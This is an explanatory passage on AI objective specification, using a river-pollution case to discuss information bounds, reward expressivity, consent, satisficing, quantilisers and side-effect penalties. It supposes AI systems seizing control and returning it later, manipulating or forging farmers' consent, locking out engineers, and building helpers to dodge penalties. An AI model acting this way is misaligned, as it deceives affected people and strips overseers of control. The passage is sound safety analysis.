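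Their first theorem gives the least information that a safe objective can contain:

N ≥ (1/p) × D

N is the number of bits of information that the written score contains about what people truly value. D depends on the safety threshold t and a baseline term b, which is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation:

D = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

D is roughly how much information the designer must supply to pick out one safe outcome, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The attainability, p, is the chance that a fully informed system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the value of p for the most attainable outcome.

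Attainability matters because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose there are a million equally likely environments, and each allows a completely different set of outcomes. The system will end up in one of them and choose the possible outcome with the highest score. To make the system safe in most environments, the designer has to make sure that the highest-scoring outcome is safe in most of the million sets. This takes about D bits for each set, or about a million times D in total.

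Marklund and colleagues conclude that a safe objective would need a "prohibitively large" amount of information, but putting numbers into the bound gives mixed results. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.001, D is 0.5 × log₂ 500 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999), or about 4 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is about the size of a novel in plain text. The table keeps the threshold at 0.5 and varies the baseline term and the attainability.

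| Baseline term b | Attainability p | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | one in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 0.001 | one in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 10⁻¹² | one in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | one in a million | 21 megabytes |
| about 2 to the power of −16 trillion | one in a million | a million terabytes |

The last row matches Marklund and colleagues' estimate for the coding agent. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need a list of millions or billions of outcomes. But D measures how hard it is to find a safe outcome, not how long it takes to describe one. A year of river data might fill a terabyte, but if one year in a thousand were safe, a designer and a system that shared a random list of possible years would need only about ten bits to agree on a safe one. For D to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes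 would have to be so rare that the baseline term, written as a decimal, began with nearly five trillion zeros.

This is more plausible than it sounds if an outcome can be any conceivable set of sensor readings, because nearly all such sets would be meaningless noise. But a designer could exclude the noise with a short rule, and a real river could not produce most of it.

Even the smallest figure in the table would be hard for a town to meet. If the designer teaches the system by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice supplies at most one bit, so the town would need at least 4 million choices. A large AI company could collect that many, but doing so would not make the objective safe, because 4 million is only the minimum.

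### Whether similar outcomes have similar value

The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, learning that people would hate a year in which all the trout died on 3 May would not help the system predict how they would feel about a year in which the trout died on 4 May. Nobody's values are like this, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

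The paper's second theorem gives a partial answer. It sorts outcomes into groups and assumes that all outcomes in a group have the same value, while the values of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the chance that the system can reach any outcome in the most attainable group.

Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping similar outcomes changes little, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. They consider the extreme case in which a system can bring about either every outcome in a group or none of them. Grouping then leaves p unchanged, and specifying the objective still takes the same enormous amount of information.

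At the opposite extreme, a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is about 63%, so the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6. Real groups will be somewhere in between. But a group such as "the river stays roughly as it was last year" seems attainable in almost any environment, since the system only has to leave the sluices alone. A single group like that would bring the minimum close to 4 bits. The theorem could then no longer rule out that a short objective is safe, though such an objective might still be unsafe.

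Another assumption is that people's values are unrelated to what is possible. This is also doubtful, because people's wishes often reflect what they know about the world. Anglers on a slow lowland river generally hope for carp, not salmon. The designer in the model also writes the score without special knowledge of the environment, whereas the town's engineers know fairly well what its sluices can do.

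These objections weaken the claim about the amount of information more than they weaken the general worry. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can usually fix any single failure after spotting it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Yudkowsky makes the same point about patches, and it doesn't depend on the amount of information.

### Why a crude target can still help

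If a very capable system is dangerous with a crude target, a less capable one may be useful with the same target. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law" and prove a version of it. They penalise the system for moving away from its default behaviour, rather than letting it choose the highest-scoring plan. A number λ sets the weight of the score relative to the penalty.

The system multiplies each plan's default probability by e^(λ × score), where the score comes from the target, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the town has two sluice timetables that are equally likely by default, and the target gives one a score of 0.6 and the other 0.5. The system picks each half the time when λ is zero, picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time when λ is 10, and almost always picks it when λ is 100.

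The theorem covers cases in which some of the best default plans are better than others. In these cases, for any amount of information above zero, some target containing no more than that amount does better than contemporary value at some value of λ. To prove this, Marklund and colleagues build a target by shrinking the true values and adding random noise. If the system pursues this target gently, the noise cancels out on average and the faint signal pushes the system in the right direction, but if it pursues the target hard, it chooses outcomes mainly because their noise happens to be high.

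The theorem proves only that some suitable target exists, so a given town's oxygen target may not be useful. A target that pointed the wrong way on average could do harm even with a small λ. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the benefit would be or how to find the right λ. Still, the farm example has the same general shape, with the true value rising to 6.66 before it falls. The town would do well if the system stopped at that peak, but it could not tell from the target's own figures when to stop the system.

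Developers already limit their systems in similar ways, by penalising a language model for drifting too far from its earlier version during training or by stopping the training early. Marklund and colleagues note that such limits also restrict how much good a system can do. A town that wants a better plan than any engineer could devise cannot get it from a system that stays close to the old keeper's timetable. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective while the system runs, partly by having the system ask people about outcomes it is unsure of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's revised targets follow the same idea, but Marklund and colleagues leave open whether updating the objective would prevent catastrophes in their own setting.

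### What language models already know

All these arguments assume that the designer has to supply the missing information. Modern AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want, so a town wouldn't need to tell a language model that poisoning the farmers is a bad way to reduce slurry.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) uses this to argue that specifying human values has turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected. Barnett distinguishes between a system that understands human values, a system that cares about them, and a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. A system that understands people perfectly might still lie to them, so understanding alone does not provide such a function. But Barnett thinks GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close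 to providing one, because people could describe a situation to it and get a sensible judgement. In his view, the complexity of human values shows only that machines have to learn them, because programmers can't write them out by hand.

Yudkowsky added a note to his essay in 2024 saying that critics had misread it. He wrote that his argument was about how much has to go into a system's goals, and that he had never claimed a superintelligence would fail to understand or predict human values. Barnett agrees that knowing human values is different from caring about them. Their remaining disagreement is over how much it helps to have a machine that can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person.

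Barnett's point also matters for the bound, because N counts all the information an objective contains about people's values, wherever it came from. If the town used a language model to score outcomes, everything the model had learned from human writing would count towards N. Half a megabyte is tiny compared with a modern language model, so the smaller figures in the table may not be an obstacle.

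A language model's judgements may be excellent for the sort of river that people write about, but a system that maximises those judgements will look for whatever scores highest, including states of the river that nobody has ever described. Suppose that one plan in every million is harmful but the model approves it. A town that asks about ten plans will probably never notice, but a system that searches a billion will find about a thousand of these mistakes on average, and some may score higher than any plan that is actually good. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and this may be a fair reading of Yudkowsky's old essay. But a capable system would search for mistakes in human judgement just as effectively.

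*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) also tested whether current systems use what they know when an instruction is incomplete, by giving 16 language models simulated tasks with unstated requirements. For example, a user who asks a system to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't want to lose files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. The models would probably do better in everyday use, because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it. They also required at least one to pass, to rule out impossible tasks.

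More recent models have the same difficulty. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that a system could work out by investigating the project. In one, a user asks for a tool that retries failed payments. The request logs show that customers whose payments timed out have usually been charged already, so a system that follows the instruction literally will charge them twice.

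The researchers compared systems that received all five requirements with systems that received only the user's first instruction, which covered at most two of them. For eight leading models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with only the first instruction. The test is strict, since a system must meet all five requirements to succeed. But the models did not close the gap even when they had four attempts and were told about the problems their work had caused. Many of them fixed the one case the user had complained about and missed the general rule behind it, or never opened the file that would have answered the question.

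These were facts about software, not moral values, and the models' results with full instructions suggest that they could often do the work once they knew what it was. This supports part of Barnett's case, because the systems could understand a requirement. They failed because they did not find out which requirements applied. In the river example, the equivalent would be a system that knew people need jobs but never checked how many of them worked at the dairy.

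Liu and colleagues also studied 100 real coding sessions between people and AI systems. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. A system that examined the project could have inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later, but the rest had to come from the users.

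## The case that some values are not states of the world

Suppose two towns each have a river polluted by dairy farms, and each puts an AI system in charge of cleaning it. In the first town, the system negotiates for two years, and the farmers agree to sell half their herds in return for compensation. In the second, it persuades the council to send bailiffs to expel the farmers from their land. Five years later, both rivers have the same oxygen and ammonia levels and the same number of trout.

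Both systems would get the same score from the river's state alone, and no instrument in the water would detect whether the farmers agreed. Some critics of physical objectives therefore think extra measurements can't solve the whole problem, because people also value how a result came about, or who brought it about.

Consent is the clearest example, and promises are similar. A town that pays a farmer £10,000 is keeping its word only if it promised him the money. Otherwise, the same payment is a gift. Fair procedure can also leave no trace in the result. The same 20 people could receive fishing permits through a council lottery or from a clerk who gave them to his friends. Authorship concerns who did the work. Volunteers who spent ten summers planting willows would probably take less pride in identical willows planted overnight by a machine.

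### Rights and control

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick criticised "current time-slice principles", under which a society's justice depends only on who has what at one moment. In his view, whether a distribution is just depends on how people came to have their shares, so two societies with identical holdings can differ in justice if people in one of them stole what they have.

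Nozick also described rights as *side constraints*, limits on what someone may do in pursuit of any goal. Suppose the river system could stop a landlord from expelling two families by expelling one family itself. It should do so if its goal is to minimize expulsions, but if the one family's right to stay is a side constraint, the system must not expel them, even though more people will lose their homes. This is hard to accept when the numbers are large, and Nozick left open whether such constraints may be violated to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror".

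*Consequentialism and Corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) applies a similar distinction to AI. A system with preferences over future states chooses a plan by what the world will be like after the plan is finished, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Byrnes's concern is corrigibility, which means that an AI system does not resist when people switch it off or change its goals. If a system's only instruction about control is that humans must be in charge in 2050, it could seize power now and hand it back on the last day of 2049, but people who ask to remain in control mean that they should have it throughout.

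Byrnes suggests building a system that judges each plan by how well it achieves the goal and how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control", then chooses a plan that does well on both. In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that earlier formal work on corrigibility had already defined rewards over whole histories, and another that the proposal was too vague to test without mathematics. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalise such an idea, and admitted to having become somewhat more sceptical of the approach. These objections weaken the proposal more than they weaken the distinction between values that are states of the world and values that are not.

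### Relationships with a river

Ecologists and economists have had the same difficulty valuing nature. In 2022 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, published an assessment of how people value nature and how researchers measure that value. It distinguishes *relational value* from instrumental value, which is nature's usefulness to people, and intrinsic value, which is the worth nature has regardless of people. Relational value is the worth of a relationship between people and a place, or among people through a place.

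Something valued only for its use can be replaced by anything that serves the same use. If a town values its river only as a source of water, a pipe that delivers the same water will do as well. But a family that has fished one bend of the river for four generations would not regard a better-stocked bend 40 miles away as a replacement.

The IPBES assessment found that 74% of recent valuation studies focused on instrumental values, 20% on intrinsic values and 6% on relational ones. Only 4% were mainly about social justice. Of more than 1,000 studies the assessors reviewed, 2% consulted the people affected about the findings, and 1% involved them at every stage. These are shares of studies, so they don't measure how much people care about each kind of value. They also don't show that relational values can't be measured, since some researchers did study them. But researchers usually learn about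 such values by talking to people, and readings from a river sensor can't replace those conversations.

New Zealand has written a relationship of this kind into law. The Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017 makes the Whanganui River a legal person and describes it as a living whole from the mountains to the sea, with "all its physical and metaphysical elements". The Act lists four intrinsic values, none of which is a limit on a pollutant. One is a saying of the Māori of the river, "I am the River and the River is me". Two people act on the river's behalf, one nominated by the Crown and the other by the Māori tribes with interests in the river.

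The idea of a river as a person is less strange in some traditions than in others. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, argues that AI developers tend to picture a person as a separate individual, whereas many societies understand people through their relationships, and some extend personhood to animals, plants and places. A lawyer need not share any of these beliefs to apply the Act, since companies are legal persons too. In practice, legal personhood settles who may speak for the river. If an AI system managed the Whanganui, it could meet every chemical limit and still wrong the river's people by ignoring its two representatives. (Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, has proposed AI systems that would act as stewards of a single place.)

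Physical conditions still matter to relationships like these. The grievances behind the Whanganui settlement included the destruction of eel weirs and the diversion of headwaters to generate electricity, and instruments could have recorded both. A family cannot keep fishing its bend if the fish have died. A specification for oxygen and flow might therefore protect some of what a relationship needs, but meeting it would not create the relationship or make up for an old injustice.

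### Values without a common scale

A different objection applies even when every outcome is entirely physical. To maximise a single score, a system has to rank any two outcomes or treat them as equal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people's preferences often have gaps, where neither option is better but the two are not equally good. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments suggesting that people have such gaps.

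In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang describes a test for whether two options are equally good. Suppose a town can either restore its medieval mill pond or let the river run freely, which would bring back 500 trout. The councillors think hard and find neither plan better. If the plans were equal, a slight improvement to one would make it better than the other, so a free river with 510 trout would be better than the pond. But most of the councillors would probably still be unable to decide, which suggests that the plans were not equal. Chang concludes that such options are "on a par", meaning that people can compare them even though neither is better and they are not equal.

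No single score can reproduce this pattern. If the pond and the 500-trout river get the same score, the 510-trout river must score higher than the pond, and if they get different scores, one of them was already better. Other philosophers think the councillors may just not know which plan is better, or, as John Broome has argued, that it may be vague which is better, as it is vague whether a man with thin hair is bald. A single score would be less misleading if the councillors were merely ignorant, because there would then be a correct score for it to approximate.

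Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving outcomes several scores, or a range of scores, so that the system can recognise a hard choice and report it. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, replies that this only postpones the problem, because the system must eventually act, and then it has to weigh the values after all, pick arbitrarily or ask people. Spizzirri rejects asking people because it would not work at scale, but whether it works depends on how often the question arises. A system that moderates millions of posts can't ask people about each one, but a system could ask a town's residents to choose between their mill pond and their trout, since that choice may arise only once in a generation.

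### Putting the history into the outcome

Some philosophers think the two valleys look alike only because the description covers the river and leaves out what happened to the farmers. If the description of an outcome includes its history, a clean river whose farmers agreed is a different outcome from a clean river whose farmers lost their homes to bailiffs, and someone who prefers the first can still be ranking outcomes. Philosophers call this *consequentialising*, because it turns a theory about rights or duties into one about consequences. James Dreier, in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), suggested that it works for any moral theory, and Douglas Portmore has since defended the claim for any remotely plausible theory.

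Nozick's case of the two families shows how much the description may have to include. A system that counts expulsions will expel one family to save two. To prevent this, the ranking has to treat an expulsion by the system itself as worse than two by the landlord. The landlord would need a different ranking, in which his own expulsions count most. Dreier accepts rankings that differ from one agent to the next. Campbell Brown, in *Consequentialize This* (2011), thinks that a theory that needs them is not consequentialist, because consequentialists hold that everyone should promote the same good. Brown also points out that some theories allow for moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. A theory that tells people to bring about the best outcome they can will always permit at least one act, so it can't allow for such dilemmas.

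Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that if a score can depend on history in any way, one could always write a score that gives 1 to exactly what somebody did and 0 to everything else. Even someone who fell into a river by accident would then count as maximising a score. Being able to rewrite a value as a ranking of histories is therefore little evidence that the value is simple enough to specify.

The philosophers' disagreement over the word "consequentialist" matters less to the town than what the town would have to measure. In principle the difference between the valleys is physical, since one has bailiffs' paperwork and angry people who remember the bailiffs. A complete enough description of the world would probably show that the farmers had not agreed. Consent may therefore be expressible as a state of the world, but anglers could no longer check the result with a test kit.

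The obvious substitute for a test kit is a record, such as a signed agreement. A signature is physical, but its meaning depends on the circumstances. Schmer-Galunder illustrates this with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a rapid eyelid movement, which may be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink. Similarly, a farmer may sign because he welcomes the deal, because someone threatened him or without having read the second page.

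When a system's score depends on signatures, they become a proxy for consent, and a capable system can get them in several ways. It could forge them or, more subtly, influence the farmers until they want what it needs them to want. *The Specification Trap* describes an assistant whose users approve actions that they would have refused before it won their trust. The assistant has their explicit approval but may have manipulated them into giving it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences whether it respects their agency or has shaped what they want. The signatures in the first valley would look the same if the system had spent its two years quietly convincing the farmers that they were failures.

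Consent can still be checked. Courts regularly question witnesses and read letters to decide whether someone signed under pressure. But this is slow and expensive, and two honest judges are much more likely to disagree than two working ammonia probes are to give different readings.

### Two sluices and one reward

Reinforcement learning has a version of this dispute in which researchers can prove results. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed with a *Markov* reward, the usual kind, which depends only on the current step.

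One of their examples has the same structure as the logical operation "exclusive or", and it can be restated easily for a river. A machine visits two sluices in turn and either opens each one or leaves it shut. The town wants exactly one sluice open, no matter which, because its side channel dries up if both are shut and a meadow floods if both are open. The machine registers only which sluice it is standing at.

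Suppose the machine receives a reward of *a* for opening the first sluice or *b* for leaving it shut, then *c* for opening the second or *d* for leaving it shut. Its four possible plans earn totals of *a* + *c* (opening both), *a* + *d* (opening only the first), *b* + *c* (opening only the second) and *b* + *d* (leaving both shut).

| First sluice | Second sluice | Total reward | Does the town want it? |
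|---|---|---|---|
| open | shut | a + d | yes |
| shut | open | b + c | yes |
| open | open | a + c | no |
| shut | shut | b + d | no |

The totals of the two wanted plans add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do those of the two unwanted plans, so both wanted plans can't earn more than both unwanted ones. If the town sets the rewards so that the wanted plans earn the same total and no plan earns more, the unwanted plans must also earn that total, and the machine has no reason to avoid the flood. Designers usually make later rewards count for less than earlier ones, but that doesn't help because it changes *c* and *d* in the same way in every row.

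Giving the machine memory solves the problem. Suppose that when it reaches the second sluice, it can also register whether the first is open. The town can then give it a reward of 1 for leaving the second sluice shut if the first is open, 1 for opening the second if the first is shut, and 0 otherwise. Both wanted plans now receive 1 and both unwanted plans receive 0.

In this case "memory" can be just a sensor on the first gate. The town wanted something physical, and the reward failed because the machine's description of the world left out a physical fact. The proof therefore doesn't show that any value lies outside the physical world. The machine needs the sensor for the same reason it would need a running count of bad days to meet a percentile limit on ammonia.

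Consent and promises also require the machine's state to include a record of the past. The town would add an entry for whether it had promised to pay the farmer, and reward the payment only if it had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that careful design of the state can do this. This entry is harder to fill in than the one for a sluice, because somebody has to decide what counts as a promise, while a sensor can record the sluice. The number of possible histories also grows quickly. A record of 30 yes-or-no events has more than a billion possible versions, so a designer has to choose in advance which parts of the past the machine should store.

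Abel and colleagues drew random tasks for small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they found some tasks that no Markov reward could express. Such tasks were more common when the acceptable plans differed more from each other. Their paper also gives a fast method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The method needs a complete description of the environment, which a town would have for two gates but not for a valley.

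The town could drop the requirement that a reward treat both wanted plans as equally good. If it will settle for one of them, it can reward opening the first sluice and leaving the second shut, and the machine will do that every time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that for any single fixed plan, some reward makes it optimal. They still think a reward should rank the other plans correctly, because a system in a complicated environment will seldom find the best one. In the river example, the first sluice might jam, and the town would then want the reward to rate opening the second just as highly.

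### When a reward is enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that, given some assumptions about what "goals" and "rewards" mean, a Markov reward can capture someone's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new. In the table, a prospect is a set of possible histories with a probability for each.

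| Condition | What it requires | What may break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other. | values without a common scale |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both A and B doesn't change which is better. | a limit on average harm |
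| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | a right that no benefit can outweigh |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories may shrink the difference in value between them but can't reverse it. | promises, the two sluices |

The two sluices violate the last condition because the machine's first step reverses the town's preference about the second. The town prefers the second sluice to open if the machine left the first shut, and to stay shut if the machine opened the first. A promise has the same effect, since it turns paying the farmer from a waste of public money into a duty.

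If preferences meet the other four conditions, whole histories can still be scored, and a designer can reward each step by how much it raises that score. This is the formal counterpart of consequentialising. Bowling and colleagues point out that rewarding steps this way may require the system to remember everything that has happened.

Side constraints can violate the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose a thriving river is best, a poor river is second, and a thriving river from which the system has expelled a family is worst. If no number of fish can justify an expulsion, any gamble that risks one is worse than the poor river, however small the risk. Probably no one could act on a view this strict, because almost every plan for a river carries some small risk of wronging somebody.

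A softer constraint that limits the average amount of harm can violate independence. Suppose the town wants as many trout as possible, provided that the system floods no more than one field a year on average. Plan A gives 100 trout and floods two fields, and plan B gives 50 trout and floods none, so the town must choose B. Now suppose there is a 50% chance of a drought, in which either plan would give no trout and flood nothing. Plan A then averages 50 trout and one flooded field, which is within the limit, and plan B averages 25 trout. The town now prefers A, although both plans have the same outcome in a drought.

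Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about combining several objectives. If any Markov reward can reproduce the combined ranking of plans, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. A constraint cannot be written as a weighted sum, except in trivial cases such as a limit that no plan can break. Neither can a ranking of plans by their worst score, unless the same score is always the lowest. English officials classify rivers by a very similar rule, "one out, all out", so even some purely physical standards may not translate into a single reward.

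A designer can avoid some of these limits by keeping the scores separate. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that a set of several rewards can pick out any chosen set of fixed plans. For the two sluices, the town could require the number of open sluices to be at least one and, separately, at most one. Each requirement is simple, and the machine meets both only when exactly one sluice is open.

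### What could have happened

Some instructions depend on what could happen, even if it never does. Skalse and Abate call these *modal* tasks and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". A system can obey this without ever going back, so a record of its actions won't show whether it obeyed. Similarly, the town might want its system never to change the river in a way that engineers could not undo.

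Free consent also looks like a modal condition. A farmer who signs has agreed freely only if he could have refused without losing his farm. Two farmers could hear the same words at similar meetings and sign on the same day, even though the system would have accepted a refusal from one and called the bailiffs on the other. Since neither refuses, even a complete record of events might be the same for both, in which case adding more history to the outcome would not show which farmer agreed freely.

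Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can replace a modal one in any single environment that the designer already understands. The designer works out in advance which states leave the option open and rewards the system for staying in them. But unless the modal task is trivial, no ordinary reward works in every environment, so the designer needs a new reward whenever the environment changes. Skalse and Abate also outline a way to train systems directly on modal tasks, using a reward that depends on a description of what each action could lead to.

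Engineers could derive that description for sluices from the layout of the river and test it by opening a gate. A description for consent would have to predict what the system and the council would have done to a farmer who said no. The best evidence would come from valleys where somebody did refuse, but a system that is good at getting signatures would leave very few such valleys.

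## The case for limits instead of quantities to maximise

An oxygen reading shows whether fish are likely to suffocate, though not whether a farmer consented. Some researchers therefore think that physical conditions work well as limits, even if they are bad goals. The town would set a range for each reading, and its AI system would get no reward for going beyond it.

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he defined an organism's living states as those in which certain *essential variables*, such as body temperature and blood sugar, stay within "physiological" limits. A mouse survives a danger if it is still in one of its living states afterwards, so Ashby could treat survival as a form of stability.

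*Design for a Self-Regenerating Organization* describes two feedback loops in Ashby's theory. In the first, a kitten near a fire keeps adjusting its distance to stay warm without getting burnt. In the second, the kitten has to change its usual behaviour if that behaviour no longer keeps the essential variables within their limits. On the river, the system would adjust the sluices from hour to hour, and would replace the whole timetable if the oxygen level kept leaving its range.

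Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses Ashby's later work to argue that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within limits rather than maximising one number. Heylighen adds that the variables interact in too many ways for any computer to evaluate every combination, so nobody can write a complete score. Limits don't remove this difficulty, because a town can omit a variable from its list of limits as easily as from a score. Limits may still reduce the damage from an omission.

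### Why a range invites fewer extreme plans

Cold water holds more oxygen than warm water, about 11 mg per litre at 10 °C and 9 at 20 °C. A system told to get as much oxygen as possible into the river might therefore chill the water. It could also inject pure oxygen, but fish can develop bubbles in their blood if the water contains too much dissolved gas. The table compares four invented plans for a hot August.

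| Plan | Oxygen, mg per litre | Score for "as much as possible" | Is it between 7 and 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | 6 | 6 | no |
| Repair the aerators at the sewage works | 8 | 8 | yes |
| Close every farm upstream | 9 | 9 | yes |
| Inject pure oxygen along the whole river | 25 | 25 | no |

A system that maximises oxygen chooses the injection, and would choose a more drastic method if it found one that added more oxygen. A system given the range gains nothing by raising oxygen from 8 to 9, so it has no reason to close the farms once it has repaired the aerators. Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that goals with a target range lower the stakes of each objective and give a system less incentive for extreme behaviour.

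The benefit depends on where the limits are set. In the earlier example of a town that forgot its farmers, a ceiling of 12.5 on both oxygen and fish diversity would have stopped the system before it harmed the farms, but the town could not have worked out that number without thinking about the farmers.

A range that only distinguishes pass from fail also works badly in an emergency. If the system can't get oxygen above 6.9 mg per litre, it scores no better for holding the level there than for letting it fall to zero. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with distance from the range. If several readings are outside their ranges, the town must also decide how much each one matters, which brings back some of the weighing that ranges seemed to make unnecessary.

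### Good enough, and making sure of it

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficing system might check possible plans one at a time and carry out the first that keeps oxygen between 7 and 12. If it starts with cheap and ordinary plans, it will probably repair the aerators. But closing the farms would also keep oxygen in that range, so a system that checked that plan first would close them.

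Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in *Satisficers Want to Become Maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer has no reason to avoid turning itself into a maximiser, or building one, if that would also produce a good enough result. A target range therefore makes extreme plans unnecessary, but it doesn't give the system a reason to reject them.

Uncertainty makes this worse. Suppose that repairing the aerators gives a 95% chance of keeping the oxygen in range all year. Closing the farms as well raises this to 98%, and taking over the upstream reservoir and locking out the engineers raises it to 99.5%. A system that maximises the probability of staying in range, instead of the oxygen itself, will lock out the engineers, and it can almost always raise that probability a little further. Nick Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014) about a machine that has to make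 exactly one million paperclips. It could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it might go on counting them forever.

The town could say that a 95% chance is enough. The aerators would then pass, and the system would gain nothing by going further. But the two drastic plans would pass as well, so the system would still need a reason to prefer the aerators.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) gives a reason not to maximise a score. A *quantiliser* starts with a collection of plans that people consider reasonably safe, such as the timetables an experienced sluice keeper might use. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the best few, for example the top 1%. The highest-scoring plan may exploit a mistake in the score, and a quantiliser would choose that plan only sometimes, while a maximiser would always choose it.

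If the system picks from a fraction q of the plans, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of a random plan from the original collection, even if nobody knows what the harm is. If one in a million of the keeper's timetables would kill the fish, a system that picks from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a deadly one.

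A one-in-10,000 risk per timetable could add up to nearly 4% a year if the system picks a new timetable every day. The guarantee also depends on how safe the original plans are. If one timetable in 200 is deadly, the system could choose a deadly one half the time. And if the keeper would never have thought of a good solution, the system won't find it either. Marklund and colleagues' theorem on limited capability leads to the same trade-off, since staying close to ordinary behaviour limits both the harm and the benefit.

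### Penalties for side effects

Other researchers let the system search more widely but subtract points when it changes things its goal doesn't mention. This applies the remedy of leaving every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The researchers avoid having to list those attributes by using general measures of how much the system has disturbed the world.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed *relative reachability* in *Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. This measure compares how easily the system can reach each possible state of the world with how easily it could have reached that state from a baseline, such as the world if the system had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states.

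For example, suppose a state that is n days away has a reachability of 0.9ⁿ. The current state, with trout in their spawning channel, has a reachability of 1. If the system drains the channel but can restore it and its trout within five days, the reachability falls to about 0.59 and the loss is about 0.41. If draining it kills the last of the trout, nobody can restore that state, so its reachability falls to 0 and the loss is 1. The method therefore penalises irreversible damage most, even if nobody has told the system that trout matter.

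The baseline is hard to choose. If the system compares the river with its condition on the first day, it may try to stop changes that have nothing to do with it, such as anglers eating their catch. If it compares the river with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues describe a system that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. After collecting the reward, the system can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back, because the vase would have broken without its help. They avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. But a system that runs a sewage works can't safely do nothing, so the town would have to use something like the old keeper's routine as the baseline.

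*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), measures changes in what the system could achieve. The designer gives the system a set of extra goals, which it doesn't pursue. Before each action, the system estimates how well it could achieve each of these goals after acting and after doing nothing, and it loses points for any difference.

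Suppose one extra goal is to send water to a meadow, and the system can currently send 40 units. A plan that silts up the ditch would reduce this to zero, a change of 40. A plan that gives the system control of the reservoir would raise it to 90, a change of 50. The reservoir plan gets the larger penalty because the method counts increases as well as decreases, which discourages the system from gaining power. In small simulated worlds, Turner and colleagues found that the method could prevent damage even when they generated the extra goals at random.

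The extra goals may miss some harms. A plan that killed every dragonfly might not change the system's ability to send water anywhere. Armstrong has also described how a system might build a helper that does the disruptive work while the system's own abilities stay the same. Both methods require someone to choose the weight of the penalty. If it is too low, the system may wreck the channel, and if it is too high, the system may never operate a sluice. Neither method can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones without more information, so a system might be penalised for bringing back the otters.

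### What fisheries learned about maximising

For much of the 20th century, fisheries managers tried to maximise a physical quantity called the *maximum sustained yield*, the most fish that people could catch every year without using up the stock. A stock produces its largest surplus at an intermediate size, because a full river has little room for more fish and a nearly empty one has few fish to breed.

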